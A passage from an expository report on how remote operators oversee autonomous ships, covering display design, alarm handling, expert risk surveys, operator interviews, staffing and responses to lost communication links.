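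Remote operation centres could get better measurements by running occasional unannounced drills during ordinary watches, with a simulated vessel on one of the operator's screens. Bainbridge warned that adding artificial computer failures to keep people alert would damage their trust in the system, so the drills would have to be rare. Even one a month for each of 20 operators would produce 240 trials a year, compared with 32 participants at NTNU. Many of the drills would come after weeks in which nothing had happened.

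## Interface studies: what an operator needs to see

An unannounced drill can show that an operator acted too late, but not what information would have prompted them to act sooner. In interface studies, researchers try to find that information by changing what is on the screen. Many of these studies concern automation transparency, the design principle of showing what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. An operator needs six kinds of information to stop a spreading fault.

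| Information | Useful form on the display | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the automation perceives | Its list of objects, drawn over a camera or raw radar image | A deleted boat leaves no gap that anyone would notice |
| What it intends | The planned track for the next few minutes | The operator overrides a sound manoeuvre, or waits for one that is not coming |
| How reliable its results are | Confidence in each object, and areas the sensors see poorly | Empty water and unobserved water look the same |
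| Its mode, and who has control | One label that never moves | A crew mistakes an engaged autopilot for broken thrusters, as on the Manawanui |
| How old the data are | Seconds since the ship took the measurement | A frozen image passes for a calm sea |
| How long remains to act | A countdown to the last useful moment | The operator studies the problem for too long |

A computer ashore will understate the age of the data if it counts from the moment a message arrives. A position that spent ten seconds in a queue would look new, although a vessel at 12 knots would have moved 62 metres in that time. The ship therefore has to timestamp each measurement, and its clock has to agree with the one ashore. Even with accurate timestamps, software can calculate the time to a collision only for objects it has detected, so a boat it missed would have no countdown.

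### A display that opens with the alarm

In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe (2021) proposed a "quickly getting into the loop" display for an operator who has been busy with other ships. The display aims to give an at-a-glance picture of the situation, show how the automation interprets it and plans to resolve it, and offer simple ways to override that plan.

A year later, Porathe sketched the display for a ship approaching from the port side that should give way but has not. The operator would see:

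1. A coloured border: yellow for information, orange for a warning or red for an alarm. Here it is orange.
2. An icon of the other ship, showing its type, its size and the angle from which someone on board would see it.
3. A countdown of 36 seconds until the automation manoeuvres by itself.
4. A symbol for daylight, visibility, wind and current. Visibility matters because different collision rules apply when it is poor.
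5. A short text giving the problem, the relevant rule and the planned action, which the operator can order immediately.
6. A map or camera view.

In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) added alternative actions that the operator could choose with a click, with manual control as a last resort. On a ship in the Viking Sky's position, one alternative would be to delay the engine shutdown, at the risk of wrecking the engines.

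In all three papers, the automation carries out its plan unless the operator overrides it. Porathe wanted to avoid a repeat of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the automation abruptly left the pilots to fly the aircraft. With a standing plan, a slow operator or a lost link does not leave a ship without control. But the automation will also carry out a bad plan unless the operator recognises it and overrides it before the countdown ends.

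Thirty-six seconds gives an operator little time to respond. The dynamic-positioning students, who were already at the screen, needed about 15 to 26 seconds just to choose a response. Porathe also intended the display for decisions one to ten minutes ahead, according to the 2021 paper, and 36 seconds is below that range. The figure comes from a sketch that illustrates a layout, so it is hardly a recommendation.

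In 2023 Porathe wrote that whether a handover should allow six seconds or six minutes depends on how far out of the loop the operator is. Porathe suggested scheduling operators at different "readiness levels" that the automation takes into account. The automation could then give an operator responsible for six ships more warning than an operator responsible for one.

A wrong diagnosis would be more serious than a short countdown. Porathe acknowledged that such an error would bring up irrelevant information and waste time. An uncluttered screen could then be worse than a cluttered one, because it omits whatever the software classed as irrelevant. If software on the Manawanui had diagnosed a thruster fault, it might have opened a diagram of the thrusters and left out the autopilot's status. Mode and data age should therefore stay on the screen whatever the diagnosis.

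### A copy of the control software ashore

When the communication link fails, the operator loses the ship's camera and radar images. Porathe suggested bridging short gaps with a "digital twin", here an exact copy of the ship's decision software running in the remote operation centre. While the link works, both copies receive the same data, so they should make the same decisions. When the link fails, the copy in the centre continues from the last data it received and shows what the ship is probably doing. It might also receive nearby vessels' position broadcasts through coastal radio.

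Porathe expected the simulation to become outdated soon. Suppose that just after the link fails, the ship's radar detects a fishing boat and the ship turns 30 degrees to avoid it. The simulation has no radar, so the simulated ship holds its course. At 12 knots, the two ships are about 190 metres apart after one minute and nearly a kilometre apart after five.

The ship's program and the centre's copy can also diverge. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, expect developers to keep updating navigation software after it enters service, with effects on its overall behaviour that are hard to predict. Software that learns may also drift from the behaviour that testers assessed. If a company updated the ship on Monday and the centre on Tuesday, the copy's predictions for that day would be based on a program the ship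 no longer used. Comparing version numbers would reveal a missed update, but might not reveal a change that came from learning.

A perfect copy of the ship's software, by contrast, repeats the ship's errors. Given the same detector reports, both programs would delete the missed boat after ten seconds. An operator might take their agreement as confirmation, but it shows only that the same software produces the same results from the same data. Agreement could help rule out a fault in the ship's computer, but not a fault in the sensors or the design.

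Commands sent during an outage create a further risk. They cannot reach the ship, but the simulated ship could easily respond to them. After seeing it turn away from danger, the operator might move on to another vessel.

A safer version would block commands, label the picture as a simulation and show the time of the last real data. It could also draw a growing circle around the ship's position, which at 12 knots would reach a radius of 370 metres after a minute. When the link returned, the centre could record how far the predicted position was from the actual one. After a few hundred outages, the centre would have enough records to decide how many seconds the simulation should run before the screen goes blank.

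### Groups, priorities, trends and brief alarms

Porathe's display presents one problem at a time, but a spreading fault may set off dozens of alarms. In a blackout, every pump and sensor that loses power can trigger its own alarm. Grouping puts these alarms under one heading, preferably with the earliest first because it is likely to be closest to the cause. It can also expose a shared cause. "Low oil on all running generators" is rightly more alarming than four separate messages about four engines.

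However, grouping alarms can hide a second fault. If the software attributes every alarm in the same ten seconds to the blackout, it could list a real fire alarm among sensors that have only lost power. The software should group only the alarms that the suspected cause explains.

The priority of an alarm should depend on how soon somebody must act and what will happen otherwise. A low oil level is routine in port but urgent an hour before a ship reaches an exposed coast in a storm. A centre with several vessels also needs one ranking across all of them. If each ship's system ranks only its own alarms, the operator may face six top-priority messages with no indication of which vessel needs action within two minutes.

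A trend display lets an operator see a problem before a value reaches its limit. If an oil tank is 40% full, its alarm is set at 30% and the level falls by two percentage points an hour, the operator can notice the fall five hours before the alarm sounds. The display would have to average the level over several minutes, because the ship's rolling makes the reading swing.

Repeated brief alarms need more care. Engineers can add a delay so that an alarm sounds only if the condition lasts for, say, ten seconds. This spares operators a message that flickers on and off, but it would also have silenced the Viking Sky's oil alarms, each of which cleared within a few seconds, according to Porathe. A safer system would count brief alarms. It could log a single one silently, but a third within an hour would trigger a lasting alarm warning that the level keeps reaching its limit, which the next operator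 on watch would also see.

These design arguments are supported by accidents rather than experiments. The right delay or count for a particular ship would have to come from its own alarm records.

### One hundred studies, few of them tests with users

For *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2026) searched four databases for work on autonomous and remotely operated vessels published between 2015 and March 2025. They found 213 records, and 100 studies remained after they removed 98 duplicates and 15 records outside their scope.

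The evidence is weaker than the count of 100 papers suggests. Twenty-six are themselves literature reviews, and many others present algorithms, risk models or interviews. Judging by the brief descriptions of methods in the appendix, only about 15 had people use a simulator, display or prototype.

| Idea | How far its developers took it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken prompts for beginners | Simulator experiment | Better awareness and decisions among novices |
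| A camera view added to radar | Bridge simulator, apparently with one operator | The operator slowed down before turning sharply, a more cautious manoeuvre |
| A retractable sign that shows nearby vessels what the ship intends | 3D simulation | No test on the water |
| Porathe's alarm display | Concept sketch | No measured effect on operators |
| Explanations that adapt to the operator | Proposed in the review itself | None yet |

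In the adaptive design, software would estimate the operator's workload from signs such as slow responses and past interventions. Based on that estimate, it would show a brief overview, the reasoning behind a decision, the decision's uncertainty, the alternatives, or instructions for an emergency takeover. This would spare a busy operator from reading an explanation meant for someone with more time.

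Adapting the display to the operator conflicts with Porathe's argument for a standard layout, that operators can learn in training where everything is. The software could also misjudge the operator. Someone who has not touched the controls for ten minutes may be watching closely or may have left the room. Until somebody tests the two designs against each other, it seems wiser to vary only the amount of explanation and keep the essential items in fixed positions.

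Some of the best-supported requests are for simpler features. Zhang and colleagues report in their review that 17 of the 32 participants in Veitch and colleagues' ferry experiment recommended better tracking of how close other boats would come, so that warnings could sound earlier. Eleven wanted 360-degree cameras so they wouldn't have to switch between angles. The participants had just tried to prevent collisions without these features, though their requests don't prove that the features would work.

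### Prototypes and predicted errors

Hoem (2022), in *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, assessed a prototype shore interface for an autonomous urban passenger ferry, using a method adapted from a scenario analysis called CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability Study). Operators take part in discussions of possible incidents to find safety problems and decide how to divide tasks between themselves and the automation.

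Hoem's main result was an initial framework for identifying interface problems during design, when designers can still change the interface. An assessment at the end can often do little more than accept or reject it. Hoem considered accurate numerical risk estimates infeasible with so little operating data, and concluded that the method needed more testing. The ferry case therefore doesn't show how much safer a ferry becomes after designers fix the problems they find.

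Porathe's 2021 paper includes an interface sketch for a ferry in Trondheim. One panel lists the routine steps of the crossing and shows 39 seconds left until docking begins. When another boat approaches, the display draws the planned route in solid green beside a "certainty index" of 98. Dashed green lines mark other routes that comply with the collision rules, and yellow and red lines mark those that do not. The operator can click on any of them.

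An operator could easily mistake an index of 98 for a 98% chance that the route is safe. The index may only measure how well the route follows the rules given the boats on the list, so a route straight through the missed boat could score just as highly.

Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, predicted design-induced errors (mistakes that a system's design makes more likely) in a remote control centre. Lynch first broke an environmental survey mission into goals and smaller steps, then applied the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), in which an analyst identifies credible errors at each step, their possible consequences and whether the operator could recover. At the step "select a vessel", for example, an operator could select the wrong one and send it a command meant for another. Showing the vessel's name and camera image beside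 the command button might prevent this.

Lynch used the findings of this and other methods to develop design principles and ways to mitigate errors. Lynch concluded that designers can apply such methods before a system or its users exist. This is an advantage for new kinds of vessel, but the errors are predictions and, like the results of STPA, depend on how the analysts describe the work.

Trials on the water are rarer. *Foundation models on the bridge* reports one in which five participants used a prototype control centre to override a real autonomous research vessel in a sheltered harbour basin. Each played a captain responsible for ten ferries, and moderators sorted their responses under situational awareness, clarity of the interface, workload and trust. A test with five people can reveal a confusing button, but it would miss a problem that affects one operator in five about a third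 of the time. Because the fleet was imaginary, the study also did not reproduce the workload of supervising ten ferries.

### Transparency, overload and trust

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, tested the effects of displaying more of the automation's reasoning. They showed 34 navigators the output of a collision avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. Four levels of transparency, from a bare decision to a full explanation, varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

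More transparency improved the navigators' awareness of the situation without adding to their mental workload. It also offset the loss of understanding that complex traffic would otherwise have caused. But when the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to grasp its decision and plan. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advised caution in time-critical uses, which are the ones where a remote operator would need the help.

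A second simulator study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025), had less favourable results. Students and licensed navigators preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every level of awareness, and participants tended towards passive decisions. The two results are compatible, because a person can understand a plan better and also become more inclined to let it run.

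Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found no sign that showing how confident the automation is guards against this. In their experiment, 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship with an imperfect advisory program, and half of them saw a confidence figure with each recommendation. Those who saw the figure followed 75% of the advice, compared with 72% for the others. When the advice to turn was wrong, they followed it 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

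The confidence figures may have been part of the problem. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the advice was right in 58% of the hardest cases and all of the easiest. A display with figures ranging from 58% to 100% might have been more useful.

Explaining the program in advance looked more promising. In an earlier experiment with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues explained beforehand which factors the program considered, including the collision rules. The students followed its wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in a previous study. They also accepted more of its correct advice to turn left, which went against the usual rule. However, the program in the previous study had not taken the collision rules into account, so the explanation may not account for all of the difference.

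Asking people whether they trust a system is a poor substitute for such measurements. In the experiment with 72 students, differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed the advice. The review by Zhang and colleagues describes simulator exercises in which most cadets and experienced navigators reported only slight trust in the automation, yet many kept relying on compromised systems at first.

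Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, found similarly cautious attitudes among 66 maritime professionals and students. Participants' trust in a simulated assistant hardly changed between a simple encounter and a crowded one, and they mostly said it had not changed their plans. Several worried about faulty sensors and over-reliance. The assistant never gave wrong advice, so the survey cannot show whether participants would have rejected such advice.

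For an urgent takeover, the evidence favours a short display of what the automation perceives, what it plans to do and how much time remains. The automation's full reasoning is better suited to training and quiet periods, when the operator can safely take a few extra seconds to read it.

### A view that bypasses the automation

Even a fully transparent system shows the operator only how it handles the information it has. In the missed-boat example, it would show an empty list of objects and a logical decision to hold course. To find out about the boat, the operator would still need a source of information that bypasses the tracker.

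The independent source also has to be free of the problem it is meant to reveal. An ordinary camera bypasses the tracker but suffers from the same glare as the detector, whereas a thermal camera may not.

Sending images that are independent of the vessel's tracker takes more bandwidth than sending the tracker's list of objects. Suppose the vessel reports 50 objects once a second, using 50 bytes for each. That takes 20 kilobits a second, while one compressed video stream might take four megabits a second, or 200 times as much. A 100-kilobyte still image every five seconds would need a twenty-fifth of the video's bandwidth, but a vessel at 12 knots would travel 31 metres between images. Sending small pictures of suspicious areas would use even less bandwidth, but if the tracker selects those areas, the pictures are no longer independent of it.

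The operator's attention is probably the tighter limit. Checking each of ten vessels' cameras for five seconds every minute takes 50 seconds, or about 83% of the operator's time, well above the 70% workload threshold that Cummings and Mitchell cited. With six vessels, the checks take half of the operator's time.

Even an operator who looks every minute has little margin. If the tracker deletes the boat just after one look, the next look comes 60 seconds later, leaving 37 of the 97 available seconds. That is exactly the time assumed earlier for understanding the problem, deciding, sending the command and starting the turn. The operator would also have to recognise a small boat in the glare at first glance.

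Software on the vessel could make the comparison continuously and send a message only when readings from two sensors conflict, for example when the thermal camera shows an object that is missing from the tracker's list. This would use very little bandwidth and leave the operator free between alarms. It would also produce false alarms from birds and waves, and the comparison program could fail without alerting anyone. A centre that relied on it would still need the vessel to send a whole camera image from time to time for somebody to check.

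## Expert judgement and interviews with operators

The master of a merchant ship already has a role much like the one designers expect of a remote operator. An officer runs the ship while the master rests or works elsewhere on board, and calls the master when a situation becomes too difficult. The master then has to work out what is happening and take control. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, used this resemblance to estimate how long a takeover lasts. They reasoned that, to the master, the ship is autonomous until somebody calls.

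### Three minutes to the bridge

The team, from Gdynia Maritime University in Poland, surveyed 47 master mariners online, 37 of whom completed the whole questionnaire. Thirty-eight had answered emergency calls, averaging about 11 each over their careers. The most common triggers were threats of collision (44%), technical failures (25%), heavy traffic (21%) and bad weather (14%).

| Type of call | Average time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Average time available |
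|---|---|---|
| Routine calls | 6.1 minutes | Not reported |
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 minutes | Not reported |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

Individual estimates varied widely, with the longest being 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Nine masters said they would need five minutes in an emergency, during which a container ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles. Experience had almost no correlation with the time needed.

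All these times are for someone on board who is away from the controls and has to get to the bridge. They fit a ship whose automation calls a small resting crew, the arrangement the team had in mind. A remote operator already at a console would be quicker, as the students in the dynamic-positioning experiment were, but we can't tell by how much because the masters did not separate the time spent walking to the bridge from the time spent understanding the situation.

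The times are also counted from the call, so they leave out how long the officer took to notice the trouble. In the missed-boat example, the operator has 97 seconds. A master who needed 2.9 minutes would be at least 77 seconds too late, even if an officer called the moment the detector lost the boat.

Masters seem to respond faster when they know that something is wrong, since they took twice as long to respond to routine calls as to emergencies. Wróbel and colleagues concluded that masters respond at about the same speed however urgent the situation is, because the times for the most recent and most stressful calls were so similar, but both of those calls were emergencies. An automated call should at least make clear whether it is routine or an emergency.

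The survey's comparison of officers' handovers with bridge alarms may be its most useful result for remote operation. In the most stressful situations, 27 of 37 masters found the officer's handover effective and only one found it ineffective, while 18 found the bridge alarms effective and 11 found them ineffective. An officer can answer questions and explain what has already been tried, but a remote operator who takes over from automation has only the display. Today's bridge alarms are a low standard for comparison, however, because they were not designed to brief someone who is taking over.

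None of the masters gave fire as a reason for being on the bridge until they reached the questionnaire's question about their most stressful call. Experts may therefore leave a rare danger off a list even if they have lived through it.

### Which human failures experts fear most

For *On the Influence of Human Factors on Safety of Remotely-Controlled Merchant Vessels*, Wróbel, Gil and Chae (2021) asked 32 people with professional or academic experience of autonomous ships how one kind of human failure contributes to another. They used a maritime version of HFACS with 21 categories on five levels: external factors such as gaps in the law, organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions such as the operator's mental and physical state, and unsafe acts.

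The experts moved an unnumbered slider for each of 75 pairs of categories on neighbouring levels to show how strongly the upper one influenced the lower. The researchers converted each position to a score from 0 to 100. The operator's condition stood out, with a median influence of 57 on mistakes due to lack of knowledge and 53 on slips and lapses. A supervisor's failure to correct a known problem also stood out, scoring 51.5 for its influence on hardware and 49 for its influence on the operator's condition.

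Wróbel and colleagues inferred a general belief that the operator's actions are the last and most important barrier against an accident. The operator comes last partly because the scheme puts unsafe acts next to the accident. It is also debatable whether the operator matters most. The strongest individual links were close to the operator, but the organisation's influence on supervision had the highest overall median, at 40, compared with 36 for the influence of preconditions on unsafe acts. The belief could be harmful if it led a company to rely on the operator to catch whatever the other safeguards missed, which the operator in the missed-boat example could not do.

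The experts also disagreed widely. The standard deviation of their scores was about 27 at each stage, compared with about 29 if they had placed the sliders at random. An average of 32 such scores is uncertain by roughly five points either way, so the leading results probably describe the panel's opinion, but small differences between categories mean little. The sliders also let experts indicate that one factor reduced another, but the analysis ignored the direction, so two experts with opposite views could have given the same score.

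A later survey produced broadly similar findings about the operator's condition. In *A human factor analysis of remote-control failure for maritime autonomous surface ships*, Li and Yuen (2024) grouped 31 human factors into ten categories and surveyed specialists in ship operations and automation. The specialists considered adverse mental states and adverse cognitive states the most threatening categories.

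Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, got a different result for a remotely controlled ship with a crew on board. They took nine collision avoidance tasks from Chinese accident reports on conventional ships, and asked ten experts what could go wrong when an operator ashore did this work with an automated system. They then ranked 14 errors, including these:

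| Rank | Error | Risk score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor coordination with the system and failed handover | 70.0 |
| 2 | Inexperience in emergencies and errors of judgement | 61.2 |
| 3 | Confusing information on the screen | 52.5 |
| 4 | Poor seamanship and incorrect operation | 51.8 |
| 5 | Failure to identify ships on the route | 50.6 |
| 6 | Overconfidence and failure to transfer control | 50.0 |
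| 7 | Miscommunication with the other ship | 49.5 |
| 14 | Operating the wrong ship | 21.8 |

The rankings differ partly because they are based on different lists. Zhou and colleagues' list had no entry for fatigue, stress or company decisions, so none of these could rank first. The 2021 scheme had no separate category for a failed handover.

The disagreement about displays is harder to explain this way. The 2021 panel gave hardware, including displays and controls, a median influence of only 22 to 32.5, depending on the unsafe act, whereas Zhou and colleagues' panel ranked confusing screens third. The grounding of the Royal Majesty, whose officers trusted a convincing map that showed the ship in the wrong place, supports the higher ranking.

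### How an opinion becomes a risk number

In a traditional failure modes and effects analysis, experts grade how often an error occurs, how severe its consequences are and how likely it is to go undetected. The analyst multiplies the three grades. On a scale of one to five, a common but harmless error might score 5 × 1 × 4 = 20, and a rare but deadly one 1 × 5 × 4 = 20. The two errors then get the same priority, even though one is deadly.

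Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this by letting experts divide their belief among five grades. For confusing information on the screen, the experts put 38% of their belief on a high frequency, 40% on average, 20% on low and 2% on very low. They did the same for severity and detection. A Bayesian network then combined the three sets of percentages into one for risk: 1% very low, 24% low, 43% average, 28% high and 4% very high. With the grades valued at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the result is:

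0.01 × 0 + 0.24 × 0.25 + 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.525

Multiplying by 100 gives the 52.5 in the ranking. This score is not a probability, and an error that scores 60 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30. The last step also discards the uncertainty the method had preserved until then. An error would score 50 if every expert considered its risk average, but also if half considered it very low and half very high.

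The scores are also imprecise. Slightly different percentages elsewhere in the same paper give the confusing screen a score of 53.5. When Zhou and colleagues shifted a tenth of the belief about its frequency, severity or detection, its score rose by between 1.6 and 2.6 points, and when they shifted all three, it rose by 6.8. Only three points separate third place from seventh, so a modest change of opinion could change the order of those places. The failed handover is more likely to stay in first place because it leads by almost nine points.

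These tests confirmed that the score rises when experts become more pessimistic, as it should. They could not show whether the experts were right, which would require comparing the ranking with errors that operators actually make.

*A risk comparison framework for autonomous ships navigation* (Fan, Montewka and Zhang, 2022) used ranges instead of single numbers to compare manual, remote and autonomous control. Ranges show uncertainty more clearly. For example, if one error scored 45 to 60 and another 48 to 56, a designer would see that the evidence did not justify ranking them.

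### When experts agree for the same reasons

Seven of Zhou and colleagues' ten experts were academics and three were ship's officers. They had two to 15 years of experience at sea, but the published details include no time spent operating a remotely controlled ship. Few people had such experience. Experts without it have to extrapolate from crewed ships, simulators and each other's papers, so they may agree because they rely on the same sources.

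A standard formula shows how little a bigger panel then helps. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is worth as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between experts' errors, 32 experts give about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and ten experts give about as much as 1.8. Adding experts who share the same errors helps little, just as adding operators helps little when they all read the same faulty display.

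Opinions can also turn into apparent facts as researchers cite them. In 2021, Wróbel and colleagues stated that their results were opinions and not necessarily facts. Three years later, Zhou and colleagues wrote that the 2021 study had shown the operator's behaviour to be a key factor in safety. An expert who read this claim before joining another panel could easily repeat it, and the new panel would then seem to confirm the first.

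An expert with different experience can add more than another expert with the same background. Lynch mapped the organisations that influence uncrewed vessels in the UK, from regulators to training centres, and asked three specialists in turn to correct the map. The third, who knew the regulatory side well, still added 14 organisations and 92 links.

### Eleven people who know uncrewed vessels

Lynch also interviewed seven operators of uncrewed vessels and four specialists in their development, trials or certification. Six of the operators averaged 288 hours' experience, about seven weeks of full-time work, and the seventh reported 50,000 hours. Most were therefore fairly new to the job too, but they could describe things that had happened to them.

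Lynch asked participants to imagine supervising a coastal survey from a remote control centre. The questions covered what relevant knowledge they already had, what information they would use, what they would do and when they would trust the vessel. Just over half of the coded remarks about decisions concerned information from the vessel and its surroundings, and only 15% concerned prior knowledge. The lower share doesn't mean that knowledge matters less, because, as Lynch pointed out, people find it hard to put their mental models into words.

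Several operators had found ways to compensate for not being on board. When the forecast swell was 0.1 metres, one operator could tell from the rolling camera picture that the sea was rougher. Another recalled fishing canoes that sound very much like the missed boat, with no AIS or radar reflector and about the colour of a breaking wave.

Operators' distrust spread from one system to another. When the AIS on one vessel failed, its operator still believed the reported position but doubted the other information coming back. Another lost trust after unexplained thruster and communication faults kept recurring at random. Distrust can be useful, and one operator expected to watch a vessel more closely after it had drifted off course for no clear reason. But distrust is also tiring and takes attention from other vessels. An operator who had crossed an anchorage with useless cameras described the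 crossing as "probably the most stressed I've ever been professionally".

So that operators would trust a system as much as its performance justifies, Lynch recommended training them on what each system can and cannot do, giving them several sources of information to compare, and explaining each failure afterwards.

The operators mainly supervised, but they worked less alone than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. One described having a surveyor "in your ear", asking for changes that would improve the data. The surveyor is in effect another controller with a different goal. Another operator said that an uncertain officer on a conventional ship would call the captain straight away. The masters in the Gdynia survey received such calls. A remote operation centre has to decide who will receive them and how quickly that person can be at the console.

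### What people mention only when asked

One participant described how crews get used to an alarm that is always on: "It's always like that. It's fine." Investigators would probably learn of this habit only after an accident. A simulator experiment would be unlikely to reproduce it, because its participants have not spent months with the same false alarm.

Another operator's vessel could survive three-metre waves, but its practical limit was much lower. In a heavy swell, the satellite antenna lost its line of sight to the satellite. The connection sometimes faltered as it switched between satellite and mobile networks, and the delay could put the vessel into a position-holding mode. A hazard analyst could use this account to add a path from the waves to the autopilot, without any equipment failure, that might be missing from the diagram. Participants also reported that lost links had led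 to collisions with navigation buoys, minor accidents that may never appear in public records.

Interviewers can also ask what somebody believed at the time. Lynch had to infer this for the crash of Watchkeeper WK050, a military drone. Its automation had correctly abandoned a landing and begun to climb, but the crew saw grass on the video feed, apparently concluded that the drone had landed beside the runway, and cut its engine. Lynch drew on the official report and discussions with four specialists to suggest that earlier landings had accustomed the crew to seeing drones drift off the centreline. This explanation is plausible, but only the crew could confirm it.

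In interviews, people forget things and may leave out their own mistakes. Lynch's two raters at first agreed on only about two-thirds of their labels for a sample of remarks. Interviewing eleven people also cannot show how common a problem is, though some of their accounts are easy to check. For example, a company that heard about an ignored alarm could look in its log to see how often the alarm had sounded and whether anyone had investigated.

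## Remote operation in service: staffing, lost links and rules

Most uncrewed vessels in commercial service in 2026 are small craft for survey and inspection work, such as checking pipelines or monitoring wind farms, according to Offshore Engineer's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026). The companies that run them describe similar arrangements ashore:

- Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, has coastal surveillance vessels in the Middle East. One of its executives, Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, wrote that several can work at once under one onshore centre, whose operators "intervene when required".
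- OMS Group opened a centre in Singapore in September 2026 for long-range vessels that survey routes for seabed cables. It employs master mariners qualified to command ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (a measure of internal volume), according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026).
- Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes uncrewed vessels that navigate themselves and notify a navigator ashore when they need support.

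These descriptions of how the work is meant to go come from companies and trade writers. "When required" could mean that the operator decides when to intervene or that the vessel sends a request. Operators who wait for a request are relying on handovers, and the vessel will not send one about a fishing boat that its tracker has deleted.

An outsider judging such an arrangement would need the number of handovers and takeovers per 1,000 hours, the hours spent in each mode and a record of link failures. A single figure for link availability would not be enough, because it doesn't show how long each failure lasts. A link that works 99% of the time might fail for about 14 minutes once a day, or for one second in every 100. A 14-minute failure could put a vessel aground, while an operator might hardly notice a one-second failure.

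British guidance is more specific about the working day. *MGN 703* (2024), from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the country's shipping regulator, covers remotely operated workboats with nobody on board. It advises owners to overlap watches so that the outgoing operator can brief the next one, and to schedule breaks with fresh air and daylight to relieve screen fatigue. It also advises them to consider the light both in the control room and around the vessel, since an operator in a sunlit office may be watching camera images of a dark sea.

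Pilots and survey specialists share a workspace at OMS Group's centre. This should help them coordinate, but the person watching for traffic can also hear people who want the vessel to stay on its survey line.

### Detecting a lost link

A vessel can detect a failed link only from the absence of expected messages. Designers can therefore have the vessel and the centre send each other a short "heartbeat" message, perhaps once a second, and treat several seconds of silence as a fault.

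A link can also fail in only one direction. If the path from the vessel to the shore fails, the operator's picture freezes, but the vessel still receives heartbeats, so it does not react. One remedy is to include in each heartbeat the time of the last message the centre received from the vessel. If that time stops advancing, the vessel's software can detect that its messages are no longer reaching the centre.

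A slow link may be worse than a lost one because the operator keeps steering from an outdated picture. If the camera picture is four seconds old and each command takes another second to arrive, a vessel travelling at 12 knots will be 31 metres beyond the position in the picture when it responds. IMO therefore expects operators of autonomous ships to monitor the link's performance and respond when it deteriorates or fails. Its Code also calls for an order of priority for data, so that a command to stop need not wait behind video when capacity falls.

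Under the Code, a single failure should not reduce the link's capacity. A second link helps only if it is independent of the first. A satellite terminal and a mobile modem use different networks, but if they share a power supply on the vessel, its failure could cause the vessel to lose both links.

### Deciding how long to wait

Most interruptions may end by themselves, and entering a fallback state has its own risks. Suppose a vessel has 20 interruptions a day, of which one in 20 lasts longer than ten seconds and one in 100 lasts longer than a minute. If the vessel enters its fallback state after ten seconds, it will do so once a day, and at 12 knots it will travel 62 metres before responding. Waiting a minute reduces this to once every five days but increases the distance to 370 metres.

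How long a vessel should wait before responding to a lost link depends on who was in control. If the operator was steering by hand, nobody is steering once the link fails, and the vessel has to respond within seconds. If the automation was steering through clear water, it can probably continue for several minutes.

But even then the vessel has lost a safeguard, because no one ashore can take over if the automation misses something. The vessel could therefore respond in stages, slowing from 12 knots to 6 after ten seconds without a link and entering its fallback state only if the link is still down a minute later.

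### Choosing somewhere safe to wait

No fallback state is safe everywhere.

| Fallback | Where it may work | Where it may cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Open sea with little traffic | A traffic lane, or close to a shore downwind |
| Hold position | Sheltered water away from regular routes | A route used by fast boats, as on Lake Erie |
| Anchor | Shallow water with a firm seabed | Deep water, or above cables and pipelines |
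| Continue the voyage | Water the automation can handle alone | A harbour entrance where the plan relied on an operator |
| Go to a waiting area | A busy lane with quiet water nearby | Anywhere, if the vessel has also lost its position |

A vessel that loses its link in the middle of a traffic lane two nautical miles wide could stop or leave the lane. If it stops, every ship approaching along the lane has to detect it and steer around it. At 6 knots it could reach the edge in ten minutes, but a ship approaching at 18 knots would cover three nautical miles in that time. Leaving the lane is therefore safer only if the vessel can still detect and avoid traffic by itself.

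Near a lee shore, one that the wind is blowing towards, a vessel that loses its link can drift aground. A vessel one nautical mile off that drifts towards the shore at two knots has 30 minutes. If the link returns after 20 minutes and the operator needs another three to regain control, the vessel avoids grounding. If the outage lasts 40 minutes, it goes aground even though it entered its fallback state as designed.

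A fault that cuts the link may also take away the fallback. An electrical failure that disables the radio could also stop the thrusters, so the vessel could not hold position or leave the lane. It might still be able to anchor if the anchor release had its own battery. Under the Code, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time if the risk assessment calls for it, and should be able to anchor autonomously or remotely in an emergency.

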